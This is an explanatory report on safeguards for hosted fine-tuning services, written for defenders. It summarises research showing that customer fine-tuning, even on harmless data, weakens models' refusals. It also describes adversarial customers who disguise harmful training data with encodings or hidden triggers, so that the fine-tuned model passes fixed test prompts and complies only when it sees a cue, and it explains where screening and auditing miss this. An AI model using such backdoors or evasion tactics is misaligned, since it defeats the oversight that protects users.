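# Fine-tuning as a service: safeguards that work without access to the training run

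## How hosted fine-tuning works and why it weakens safety training

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A law firm might do it to get summaries in its own format, or a retailer to get a support assistant with the right tone. In fine-tuning as a service, a provider trains its hosted model further on a customer's data or instructions and serves the result over the internet. The customer needs no hardware and never handles the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers also use training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and a customer's fine-tuning can undo that teaching. Sometimes the customer wants this, but it can also happen with training data that nobody would object to.

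Hosted fine-tuning involves four parties. The model developer builds the starting model, which is the safety-trained model before any customer fine-tunes it. The host runs the training and serves the fine-tuned model. The customer supplies the data and builds the fine-tuned model into a product, and the end user types into that product. OpenAI is both developer and host. On its Foundry platform, Microsoft hosts models built by other developers, and its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists OpenAI's GPT-4.1 alongside models from Mistral, Alibaba and Meta. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service, according to its *Deprecations* page, but other hosts are continuing theirs, including Thinking Machines Lab (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026).

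### One job from start to finish

The customer first writes a text file with one example conversation per line. Each conversation usually contains a system message (standing instructions for the model), a user's message, and the reply the customer wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. Microsoft has the same minimum, but warns that ten examples are too few to influence replies noticeably and advises using hundreds or thousands.

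Next the host screens the file. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes an automated check that runs when the customer starts a job, not when the file arrives. Once a file passes, the customer can use it in later OpenAI jobs without delay. Microsoft checks the file's format and, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, also looks for harmful content in the training data.

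Next, the customer picks a starting model and a training method for the training run. On Microsoft's platform, the customer can also adjust three settings: the number of epochs (passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each update is). The host controls everything else. A run takes minutes to hours, during which the customer can watch curves of the training loss and of the share of tokens, or word fragments, that the model predicts correctly. These curves measure how well the model fits the customer's examples. They don't measure refusals, so a job that destroys the safety training can look normal. After each epoch, the host saves a checkpoint, a complete working copy of the model, and keeps the last three.

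OpenAI and Microsoft test the fine-tuned model for harmful output before release. A model that passes gets an identifier, which the customer's software uses in its requests in place of the starting model's name. The weights stay with the host. Microsoft promises customers exclusive use of the models it fine-tunes and serves for them, but does not let them download those models. Both companies also accept some fine-tuned models as the base for another job, so a model in service may have gone through several rounds of customer training.

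### Three training methods, and adapters

Supervised fine-tuning is the default, and most of the research concerns it. The model sees a prompt and the desired reply, and training makes that reply more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as choosing the weight change Δθ that minimises

L(Δθ) = − Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

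Here θ stands for the starting model's weights, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the system message, user message and desired reply in example i. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of every token in every reply. The sum includes only the customer's examples. If none of them contains a harmful request, the loss is the same whether the model would refuse such a request or answer it in full.

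Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, measuring both against the model's original probabilities.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program that gives each reply a numerical score. According to OpenAI's description, the platform samples several replies to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there are no successful replies to reinforce.

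Any of the three can update all the weights, but hosts often train an adapter instead. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft uses. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected weight matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For example, a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. A LoRA correction of rank 16 needs one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together have 131,072 entries, or about 0.8 per cent of the original number. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical share of weights that such methods train at under 1 per cent. A host can therefore keep one shared copy of the large model and a small file for each customer.

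### What safety training is

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, some of it vile or dangerous, and after this stage it will continue almost any text in kind. The developer then trains it to behave as an assistant, typically in two steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning on examples of good conduct, including refusals of harmful requests. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgements of which replies are better. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

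Safety training is itself fine-tuning. It changes the same weights that the customer's job will later change, through the same sort of updates, and nothing protects the result from that job. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes hosted fine-tuning as a pipeline of two stages, safety training and then customer training. It explains that providers do not usually repeat the full safety training after each job because doing so would cost too much and could damage the customisation the customer paid for.

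### The 2023 result

Qi and colleagues showed that a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. In 2023 they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public interface, where the only setting they could change was the number of epochs, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmful response rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

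Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8 per cent to 88.8 per cent, for less than $0.20. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8 per cent. None of the GPT-3.5 Turbo jobs triggered OpenAI's data screening at the time. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.3 per cent to 50.0 per cent with ten examples, in a run of five weight updates, and to about 80 per cent with fifty. Microsoft's advice that ten examples are too few to change a model's replies noticeably is therefore wrong about refusals, though it may be sound for tone and format.

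The models answered the harmful requests in the test even though these did not overlap with the training examples. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Stanford HAI, 2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, interprets this to mean that fine-tuning removes the guardrails from bad behaviour already in the model and adds no new bad behaviour.

Harmless data did less damage, but still a substantial amount. One epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent and that of Llama-2 from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. With Dolly, a similar collection, the rates rose from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent. The baselines differ because each dataset had its own system message, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training. On Llama-2, larger learning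 rates and smaller batches generally increased the harmfulness rate, while extra epochs did not always do so. Qi and colleagues worried that a company building a chatbot for high-school pupils might trust the starting model's reputation, unknowingly weaken its safety training, and never check the result.

### The effect in newer models

Fine-tuning still weakens safety training in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2, at least in those that outsiders can examine. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on harmless data. Three of the datasets contain instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two contain narrower tasks, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Each LoRA job used 1,600 examples,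 and they ran every combination three times with different random seeds. In 84 of the 138 jobs, the harmful response rate rose by at least ten percentage points, the paper's threshold for weakened refusal.

| Starting model | Harmful response rate before | Jobs that weakened refusal | Rate after those jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% |
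| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8% |

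The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Among the seven models other than Qwen3-30B-A3B, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA jobs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The two narrow tasks mostly had little effect on refusal, but school mathematics raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points, for no obvious reason. Jobs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26. A customer therefore cannot predict the outcome from the dataset alone.

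Cao and colleagues tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters and did not test reinforcement fine-tuning. We also can't tell from their results whether the problem has got better or worse since 2023, because their test requests, judges and training settings all differ from those of Qi and colleagues.

Measurements of this kind may also overstate how much safety a model has lost. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on harmless data and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. On tasks with checkable answers, harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell back, and both of their 8-billion-parameter models finished roughly where they had started. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered everything with a single letter, including requests for dangerous advice. The automatic judge marked many of those letters as unsafe, although they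 reflected a loss of competence rather than safety. I doubt this explains the results in the table above.

Cao and colleagues used two judge models with a separate label for incoherent text. Their judgements of whether a reply complied matched in 98.7 per cent of the LoRA cases.

### Why harmless training undoes refusals

Qi and colleagues guessed that the model might forget its safety training, as neural networks often forget old tasks while learning new ones, or that practice at being helpful might conflict with the habit of refusing. Later researchers proposed a more specific cause, a minority of unusual examples whose updates happen to work directly against the weights that matter for safety. If those examples were the only cause, a host could solve the problem by finding and deleting them.

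Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning on the examples that conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on random ones. All three sets did comparable damage, so refusals can break even without conflicting examples.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why avoiding the sensitive directions at the start of training may not help. Even if the first updates avoid them, the curvature of the customer's loss bends the later path towards them, and under the paper's conditions the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. Cao and colleagues' results fit this law poorly. An eighth of the way through the runs that weakened refusal, the harmful response rate had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points, where a fourth-power law would predict almost no rise. The harmful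 response rate is not identical to the loss of alignment in the theorem, which also covers only runs that meet its conditions, but these jobs do not seem to weaken alignment slowly.

The best-supported explanation so far is that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them. In Guo and colleagues' account, the model learns what harmful content looks like during its original training, and safety training routes that knowledge to a refusal. They measured how sensitive the model's refusals are to small weight changes. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in a component of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to a science quiz. Quiz accuracy fell by about 10 per cent, while harmful response rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent.

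Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each starting model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply begins, the separation shrank to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87 per cent in models whose refusal had held. The probes did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources, and they can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

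If the knowledge survives, repair should take little effort, and Guo and colleagues found that it did. A few safety examples brought refusals back. Starting the model's reply with a fixed, refusal-style opening cut the harmful response rate by 50 per cent without changing the weights.

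## The threat: malicious customers, careless customers and what counts as a successful defence

The customer chooses a dataset D and some of the training settings used to fine-tune a starting model M, and can then send any prompt to the fine-tuned model, M_D. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses this notation to describe a customer who wants M_D to help with something that M would refuse.

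Most papers describe the customer's dataset D by its harmful ratio p, the share of records that pair a harmful request with a reply that complies. A dataset of 1,000 records with p = 0.05 contains 50 such records. Huang and colleagues allow p = 0, so their threat model also covers customers whose data is entirely harmless.

Researchers disagree about how much else the customer controls. Huang and colleagues assume that the customer has no say over the training settings, while Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, assume that the customer can set them, including the learning rate. The second assumption is closer to Microsoft's service, where customers can scale the learning rate. Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate for their demonstration, partly because it kept the harm down. A defence that works at that rate may fail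 against a customer who raises it.

The defender's powers also vary between papers. In *Antibody* (2026), the provider controls the whole training process, while in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) it controls only the safety training before the customer's job and never sees D.

### Three kinds of customer

Some customers upload nothing harmful and still get a less safe model, as happened in 84 of the 138 jobs that Cao and colleagues ran. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering. Screening out harmful records cannot prevent it, because there are none. But the customer does not want an unsafe product, so the host can add safety examples, repair the weights or send a warning without expecting resistance. The damage also tends to appear on ordinary harmful prompts, where a simple test can find it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of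 Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a broad change safety alignment drift, a term that also covers a model that starts refusing harmless requests.

Other customers upload a dataset with some harmful records in it. Huang and colleagues think this usually happens through carelessness, when the customer collects records in the course of business and does not, or cannot, check them. They also describe malicious customers who want to get the host into legal trouble by making its servers produce harmful answers. Screening can help in both cases because the dataset contains harmful records that it could find.

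A filter may have to find nearly all of the harmful examples. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that undefended fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B with a harmful response rate of 66.5 per cent at p = 0.05 and 70.5 per cent at p = 0.3, where p is the harmful share of the training data. On those figures, a filter that cut the harmful share from 30 per cent to 5 per cent would lower the rate by only four points. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) reports a steeper rise for Qwen-3.5-4B, from 42.5 per cent at p = 0.05 to 54.6 per cent at p = 0.5. That model's rate before fine-tuning was 35.0 per cent, so filtering would have achieved more in this experiment.

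In both experiments, accuracy on the customer's task stayed at 95 per cent or above at every harmful ratio. A customer who checked only that accuracy would notice nothing wrong.

The hardest customer to stop is an adversary who designs D to pass inspection. This customer can spread the harm across records that each look harmless, or hide it behind an encoding or a trigger. A reviewer who reads the records one at a time may then find none that are harmful and put the harmful ratio p at 0, the same as for an honest customer. M_D may also behave normally until a prompt contains the right cue. To catch this customer, the host has to examine D as a whole, test M_D with access to D, or monitor the prompts the model receives in service.

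Few researchers have tested their defences against such an adversary. The survey by Huang and colleagues lists the data used to test each defence it covers, and nearly all of the experiments used only plainly harmful records, ordinary harmless ones, or a mixture of the two. Good results in those experiments are evidence that a defence works against careless customers and unsophisticated attackers, but only weak evidence that it works against anyone who knows how the host screens data. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, therefore recommend that researchers also try attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

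### Two conditions for success

Rosati and colleagues proposed four conditions for a successful defence:

- Resistance: harmful training does not push the model's harmfulness above a threshold φ. In the strong form this holds however long the attacker trains. In the weak form it holds until training costs more than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the defended model is about as good at harmless tasks as the original.
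- Generalisation: the defence works on harmful data that the defender has never seen.
- Trainability: the model still learns harmless tasks about as well, and about as fast, as it would without the defence.

Rosati and colleagues treated trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning can hardly treat it as optional, because trainability is the product. Huang and colleagues reduce the list of conditions to two, resistance and stability, but by stability they mean performance on the customer's own task, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues call trainability.

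For hosted fine-tuning, the two conditions are

H(M_D) ≤ φ when D comes from a careless or malicious customer, and

U(M_D) ≥ U₀(D) − ε when D comes from an honest one.

H is the harmful response rate and U is accuracy on the customer's task. U₀(D) is the accuracy the same job would reach with no defence, and ε is the loss of accuracy the host is willing to impose. H also has to stay below φ for honest customers, because fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe.

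A defence can meet either condition perfectly and still be worthless. Suppose a customer wants a model to sort insurance claims. The starting model sorts 55 per cent of them correctly and answers 2 per cent of harmful prompts. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Defence | Harmful response rate after a harmful job | Accuracy after an honest job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Skip the training and return the starting model | 2% | 55% |
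| Make the model refuse every prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Delete records that contain a few banned words | 66% | 90% |
| Effective defence | 6% | 87% |

Total refusal would rank first in a paper that reported only the middle column. If the paper reported only the last column, the banned-word filter would tie with having no defence and rank above the only defence worth using.

Defences that block jobs concentrate the loss of usefulness on the honest customers they reject. If a screen wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest jobs and leaves the rest alone, average accuracy falls only from 90 to about 88 per cent, counting rejected customers as keeping the starting model, but one honest customer in twenty gets no fine-tuned model. For such defences, the false positive rate is therefore a better measure of lost usefulness than average accuracy.

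The same problem occurs in real experiments. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) mixed with an equal number of harmful records. With no defence, the model reached 63.3 per cent accuracy and a harmful response rate of 63.7 per cent. Two of the defences they tested, SafeLoRA and AsFT, held the harmful response rate to about 35 per cent, the same as before the job. But accuracy with these defences was under 14 per cent, down from 17 per cent before the job, so a customer would have been better off with the original model.

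The same defences did well on an easier task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2). Both reached 95.2 per cent accuracy, against 97.3 per cent with no defence. But the off-the-shelf model already scored 91.5 per cent, so there was little learning for a defence to obstruct. Rosati and colleagues had recommended testing trainability on tasks that models do badly without training. Sentiment and topic classification remain standard tests in this literature, but high accuracy on them is poor evidence that customers can still train models effectively under a defence.

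Attackers also want the model to stay useful. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model becomes more harmful while largely keeping its general abilities. They found that without this requirement, some models scored as very harmful even though they had lost much of the competence that would make their answers dangerous.

### How researchers measure harm

The usual test is to give the model a fixed set of harmful prompts and have a judge label each reply. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on examples of harmful text, or a general language model with written instructions. The harmful response rate is the share of replies that the judge labels harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, used 700 prompts and a classifier that gives each reply a probability for every category of harm. They counted a reply as harmful if any of these probabilities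 exceeded 0.4.

Harmful response rates from different tests are not comparable. Before any customer training, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.7 per cent in Cao and colleagues' test and 55.3 per cent in Entesari and Fazlyab's. Both teams used the same publicly available chat model, so the gap comes from their prompts, judges and settings. The useful measure is the change in the rate on a single test from before a fine-tuning job to after it.

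Even then, the starting model's harmfulness needs checking. Rosati and colleagues suggest setting φ at the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before the attack. Entesari and Fazlyab similarly give the model extra safety training, then use its state just before the customer's job as the baseline for each defence. For Llama-3.1-8B, that extra training raised the harmful response rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. A defence that returned this model to its "aligned" level would meet the standard even though more than three-quarters of the replies would still be harmful by the paper's measure.

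The choice of judge can also change the conclusion. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. A human annotator found 4.2 per cent of one model's replies harmful and 5.0 per cent of the other's. The automatic judges' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and two of them disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. One, OpenAI's moderation classifier, is given only the reply, not the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The replies came from a prompt attack without fine-tuning, but researchers use the same kinds of judge for fine-tuned models.

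The measured rate also depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues had a judge score replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 per cent. Qi and colleagues counted only 5s in their 2023 experiments, so a looser cutoff could only have raised their figures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their average accuracy was only slightly above chance. But the sample was unusually hard, because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and many of them came from attacks that distort the text. The result shows that judges are bad at sorting doubtful cases, but they may still be able to tell a refusal from a set of instructions. The evidence for ordinary fine-tuned models is more reassuring, since Cao and colleagues' two judges nearly always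 agreed on whether a reply complied, although both could have made the same mistakes.

A low overall rate of harmful replies can also hide a high rate in one category. If a model gave three harmful replies to Qi and colleagues' 330 prompts, all in the same category of 30, the overall rate would be 0.9 per cent but the rate in that category would be 10 per cent. Entesari and Fazlyab prove a general version. Let Z be the amount by which safety worsens on a randomly chosen prompt, and suppose a defence guarantees that the average of Z is at most μ. Safety can still worsen by more than a threshold τ on a share α of prompts, provided that ατ < μ. With μ = 0.1 and τ = 1, for example, safety could worsen by 1.1 on 9 per cent of prompts and stay the same on the rest, and the average would be 0.099.

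### What a fixed set of prompts can miss

All these tests measure behaviour only on the prompts that the tester thought to include. Call that set Q, and let t be a change to a prompt that only the adversary knows, such as adding a cue or rewriting the prompt in a code. M_D can refuse every prompt in Q but comply with the same requests after t, so its harmful response rate can be zero on Q and may be close to 100 per cent on t(Q).

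Testing more prompts of the same kind does not solve this. If a model gives no harmful replies to 330 randomly chosen prompts, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of harmful replies to such prompts is below about 0.9 per cent. With 33,000 prompts, the bound falls to about 0.009 per cent. Neither bound applies to prompts that contain the cue, because the sample contained none.

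The tester therefore needs a clue to t, and the most obvious place to look is D. Egler and colleagues found that several maliciously fine-tuned models looked fairly safe on a standard test but harmful once the prompts matched the disguise in the training data, which is why their auditing agent can read D as well as query the model. For an outside auditor who can only send prompts to M_D, and so lacks that clue, a low harmful response rate is good evidence against accidental damage but much weaker evidence against a deliberate adversary.

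### Why released weights are a different problem

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model without a host. The user chooses the data, the loss function and every setting, and can edit the weights directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone holding the weights can also easily disable add-on safeguards such as filters. The only defences left are those built into the model before release, and they have to survive any changes the user makes to it.

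Safeguards in open-weight models have not held up well against attack so far. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 of these models, five of them with added tamper protection, against nine kinds of attack, searching over 40 combinations of settings for each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the replies were. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 while lowering the score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

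Those results describe a worst case that a hosted customer cannot easily reproduce. Forty attempts on a downloaded model are private, whereas a hosted service would have records of forty paid jobs and their datasets. The host can also refuse a job, withhold the fine-tuned model, filter its replies or close the account. Youstra and colleagues therefore describe hosted fine-tuning as the narrower attack surface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and says that providers of closed models have greater control and monitoring.

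Screening uploads also changes what attackers do, because it gives them a reason to disguise their datasets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) discusses developers who offer hosted fine-tuning as a trial before they release a model's weights. Such a developer will typically leave the training data unrestricted to see how people would really misuse the model, so malicious users have little reason to disguise their datasets.

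## Why a defender may have no control over the optimiser or the data

In most papers on hosted fine-tuning, the defender is the provider, which runs the training and can change how it works. In *Antibody*, the defender has "full control over the fine-tuning process" and weights each example in a batch so that the model learns less from the harmful ones. In *Safety Anchor*, the provider cannot inspect the customer's private data, but it still changes the loss function, adding a penalty when the model's internal response to a few dangerous questions drifts from the starting model's.

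A defender without this control can use few of the published methods. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of keeping or restoring refusals on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. For GPT-4.1, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, it compared just two, both of which rely on added safety examples. The other six change the loss, the weights or the original safety training, which customers cannot do through the interface.

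### Defenders without control

A business that fine-tunes a model through another company's interface controls little beyond the data and a few settings, so it has to trust the host to do the training properly. This is true of both Microsoft's platform and Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this customer as the defender and a dishonest provider as the attacker. In their system, the provider records cryptographic fingerprints of the model's intermediate states during training and sends them to the customer. After training, the customer picks a few small blocks of the computation, each covering some of the layers and training steps. A sealed area of a processor on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and checks that the results match the fingerprints, without revealing the weights. If enough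 blocks match, the customer has good evidence that the provider trained the right model on the right data with the agreed settings. This is not evidence that the model is safe, because an honest run on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

A cloud host that serves another developer's model has the opposite problem, because it runs the training but did not build the model. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and seven of Meta's Llama models alongside Amazon's own. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies each developer's inference and training software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore knows how the safety training worked but cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and replies. Some developers require human review of prompts and replies as a condition of access to their models,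 but AWS does the review and does not share the content with them. A defence like *Antibody*, which prepares the model during safety training and then reweights the customer's data, would need the two companies to work together.

On some services, customers write the training procedure. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* write a program that supplies the data and the loss function and controls when the weights are updated. The host's machines carry out "the exact computation you specified". Fireworks AI has a similar interface. The customer's loss function receives the probability the model gave each token, and the service computes the gradients. A host that added a safety penalty to the loss without telling the customer would no longer be running the computation the customer specified.

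Screening the data is also harder on these services. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model will learn to give any harmful replies in the dataset, but a customer using a custom loss function may be training the model to avoid them. Tinker also lets customers download their trained weights and run them elsewhere, where the host cannot monitor them.

Other hosts could read the customer's data but may not be allowed to. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* lists privacy, contracts and operational limits as reasons a provider might be unable to inspect everything. *DP-SelFT* (2026) notes that sending medical records or company documents to an outside service may break regulations or internal rules, so many organisations fine-tune an open model on their own machines, even if that model is worse. A host that wants their business therefore has a reason to promise not to inspect their data.

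Some technologies enforce that promise technically. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes hardware that keeps fine-tuning datasets and model weights encrypted while a job is running. *PrivTune* (2025) goes further by splitting the model between customer and provider, so that the provider neither reads the text nor computes the loss. The customer's device runs the text through the first few layers, adds noise to the result and sends only that to the provider, which runs the remaining layers. The customer then calculates the gradient of the loss at the model's output and sends it back, and the provider uses it to update the weights.

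Confidentiality does not always rule out screening. In its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab promises to protect customers' confidential datasets, though it reserves the right, "but not the obligation", to review customer content by automated or manual means. Even with encrypted data, a screening program could in principle run inside the protected hardware and output only the result, if the customer agreed.

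A platform that serves adapters trained elsewhere has never had access to the training run or the data. Together AI lets customers upload a LoRA adapter from their own machine or from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and serves it on top of a supported base model. Before deployment, Together AI automatically checks that the file is in the right format and that the adapter fits the base model. Neither check would reveal whether the adapter had removed the model's refusals. W&B, another platform for AI developers, also accepts adapters that customers trained locally or with another cloud provider.

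Such a platform still has the original weights and the change to them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies a defender in this position, who has the model from before and after a harmful job but not the training data. With a LoRA adapter, the platform does not need to subtract one model from the other, because the adapter file already contains the change.

Outside auditors usually have the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third parties can often only send prompts and read replies, and that even this depends on the developer's goodwill. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue switches on. An auditor who finds a problem can only report it to someone with more control.

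### Why full control may not be enough

Even a provider that owns the model, runs the training and reads the data may prefer to leave the training run alone, partly because a defence that changes it usually adds computation to every job. Li and colleagues point this out about a defence that alternates between the customer's examples and safety examples. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the extra computing time ranged from 0.02 GPU hours, for a brief repair after training, to 2.45, for a method that reshapes the loss token by token. Customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models on OpenAI's service, according to Jin and colleagues. For 100,000 jobs the size of the one in the experiment, the repair would add 2,000 GPU hours and the loss-reshaping method 245,000.

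Another reason is the variety of training methods. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning for models from several developers, ranging from 1.5 billion to 120 billion parameters. A defence that gives less weight to harmful example replies cannot work in reinforcement fine-tuning, which uses no example replies. Li and colleagues found that researchers had not yet studied how some leading defences perform under preference or reinforcement training. A test of the finished model can be used after any of the three methods.

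Finally, a better training procedure does not protect models that customers have already fine-tuned. To apply it, the host would have to rerun the old jobs, which requires the original data and produces a different model from the one the customer tested and built into a product. The practical options for these models are to test them, repair their weights or monitor them in use.

### What each level of access allows

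A defender's role is a poor guide to what it can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns incident investigations, defines access by what an investigator can obtain, because the same organisation may have different access in different incidents. This definition also suits hosted fine-tuning. For example, Together AI has the training data for the jobs it runs itself but not for the adapters its customers upload.

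Five kinds of access matter in hosted fine-tuning:

| Access to | Safeguards it makes possible | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | Change the loss, give examples different weights, limit or redirect updates, freeze parts of the model | A host that uses its own training procedure |
| The dataset | Screen out harmful examples, add safety examples, design tests around the data | The customer, and a host that may read uploads |
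| The finished weights or adapter | Look for signs of tampering, compare with the starting model, repair the weights | The host, and a platform that serves uploaded adapters |
| Activations or token probabilities | Apply probes to the activations, look for suspicious patterns in the probabilities | The host, and some auditors |
| Text only | Send test prompts, change the instructions in the system message, filter prompts and replies | The business customer; an outside auditor can only test |

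The last three rows are ordered levels of access to the model. Anyone with the complete weights can run the model and obtain its activations, probabilities and text, but someone with only the text cannot recover the weights. Access to the dataset is separate from these levels. A business customer typically has the data and the text, but not the weights, activations or probabilities. A platform serving someone else's adapter has the weights and can obtain all the model's outputs and activations, but it does not have the data.

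This gives the customer one advantage over a better-equipped platform, because the data may contain the clue a tester needs to find a disguised attack.

Filtering also works only for a party that stands between the user and the model, such as the host or a business whose product contains the model. An auditor with the same text-only access can test the model but cannot block a reply. Restricting who may fine-tune requires control over customers' accounts but no access to the model.

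Li and colleagues note that defences that need less access are easier to deploy but usually less able to detect or repair damage. A fair comparison between two defences therefore has to account for the access each one requires. An auditor who cannot get the weights cannot use a method that needs them, even if it is more accurate than one that needs only text.

### Two meanings of "black-box"

In some papers, "black-box" describes the attacker's view. Li and colleagues use "black-box fine-tuning interface access" for an attacker who can only upload data and observe the resulting model's output. The provider may still see and control everything, so a paper about defending against black-box fine-tuning attacks can propose a defence that requires complete control of the training run.

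Here, a "black-box" defence is one that leaves the training run untouched and acts only on what goes into it or comes out of it, for example by screening the data, repairing the finished weights or filtering replies. This meaning covers more than text-only access, where the defender can send prompts and read replies but cannot see weights, activations or probabilities. Li and colleagues use "black-box" for a defender with text-only access and "white-box" for one with the full weights, so they would class many weight repairs as white-box.

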